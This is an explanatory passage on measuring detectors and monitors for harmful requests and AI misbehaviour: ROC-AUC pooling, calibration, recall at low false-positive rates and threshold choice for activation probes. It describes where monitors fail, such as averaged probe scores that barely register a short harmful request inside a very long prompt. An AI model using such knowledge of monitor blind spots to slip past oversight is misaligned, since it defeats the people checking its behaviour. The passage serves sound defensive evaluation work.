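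*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports five probes that had ROC-AUCs of at least 0.996 on data like their training data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on a new set of closely matched harmful and harmless cases. Within the matched pairs, the probes still often scored the harmful case higher than the harmless one.

Pooling can also hide calibration errors. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a language model that estimates the probability that another AI system has misbehaved. Across the pooled test files, its average probability was 0.344 and the share of positives was 0.362, so it looked well calibrated. Within single files, its probabilities did not match the share of positives, although the median ROC-AUC was 0.905.

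If one threshold has to serve mixed traffic, the pooled ROC-AUC is more relevant, provided the test mixture resembles real traffic. If each domain can have its own threshold, the ROC-AUC within each domain is a better guide to what the detector can achieve.

### Monitors for rare events

Suppose a monitor checks a million requests, 100 of which are harmful. The table compares two detectors that both have a ROC-AUC of 0.921. The first has the scores from the normal example, where harmful and harmless requests have equally spread scores. In the second, the scores of harmful requests are spread twice as widely as those of harmless ones.

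| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful requests caught, equal spreads | Harmful requests caught, wider spread | Balanced accuracy, equal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 159,000 | 84 | 86 | 0.841 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 37 | 66 | 0.681 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 14 | 51 | 0.568 |

Balanced accuracy weights both classes equally, so it is highest in the first row even though only about one flag in 1,900 there is correct. If reviewers can check only 1,000 flags, the second detector finds more than three times as many harmful requests as the first, a difference that ROC-AUC doesn't show. Reviewers need to know the true positive rate (recall) at a false-positive rate that produces no more flags than they can check.

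*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) therefore reports recall at a 1% false positive rate as well as ROC-AUC. McKenzie and colleagues also report both. Their probe's recall at that rate was 43%, and they conclude that it could not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. It could still serve as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers a further check.

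Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The probe they selected scores short stretches of a prompt and takes the highest score. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. At those rates, a million requests with 100 attacks among them would produce about 7,000 false alarms, and the probe would catch 91 attacks. When they sent the cases in which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, to a larger language model, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the larger model alone.

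On prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the selected probe missed 3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary requests. The linear probe in the first table averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request in a long prompt barely changes it. Another design, which used the highest score of any token, missed no attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. A longer prompt has more chances of containing a high-scoring token, which could raise the scores of all long prompts. Without a ROC-AUC for the long prompts, it's unclear how much of either failure a new threshold would fix.

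A user can reset a monitor's threshold for a rare event without any harmful examples. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the score that 1% of all traffic exceeds is almost exactly the score that 1% of harmless traffic exceeds, so the user can find it from unlabelled requests. Halawi and colleagues' median uses the same idea at a different point of the distribution. This method sets the false-positive rate but doesn't measure how many harmful requests the monitor misses.

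Measuring a very low false-positive rate also takes many harmless cases. McKenzie and colleagues' smallest test set has 86 conversations, half of them labeled harmless. One false alarm among those 43 is a rate of 2.3%, so a 1% limit allows none. At a rate of 0.1%, even 10,000 harmless cases would produce only about ten false alarms, and that count would typically vary by about three by chance.
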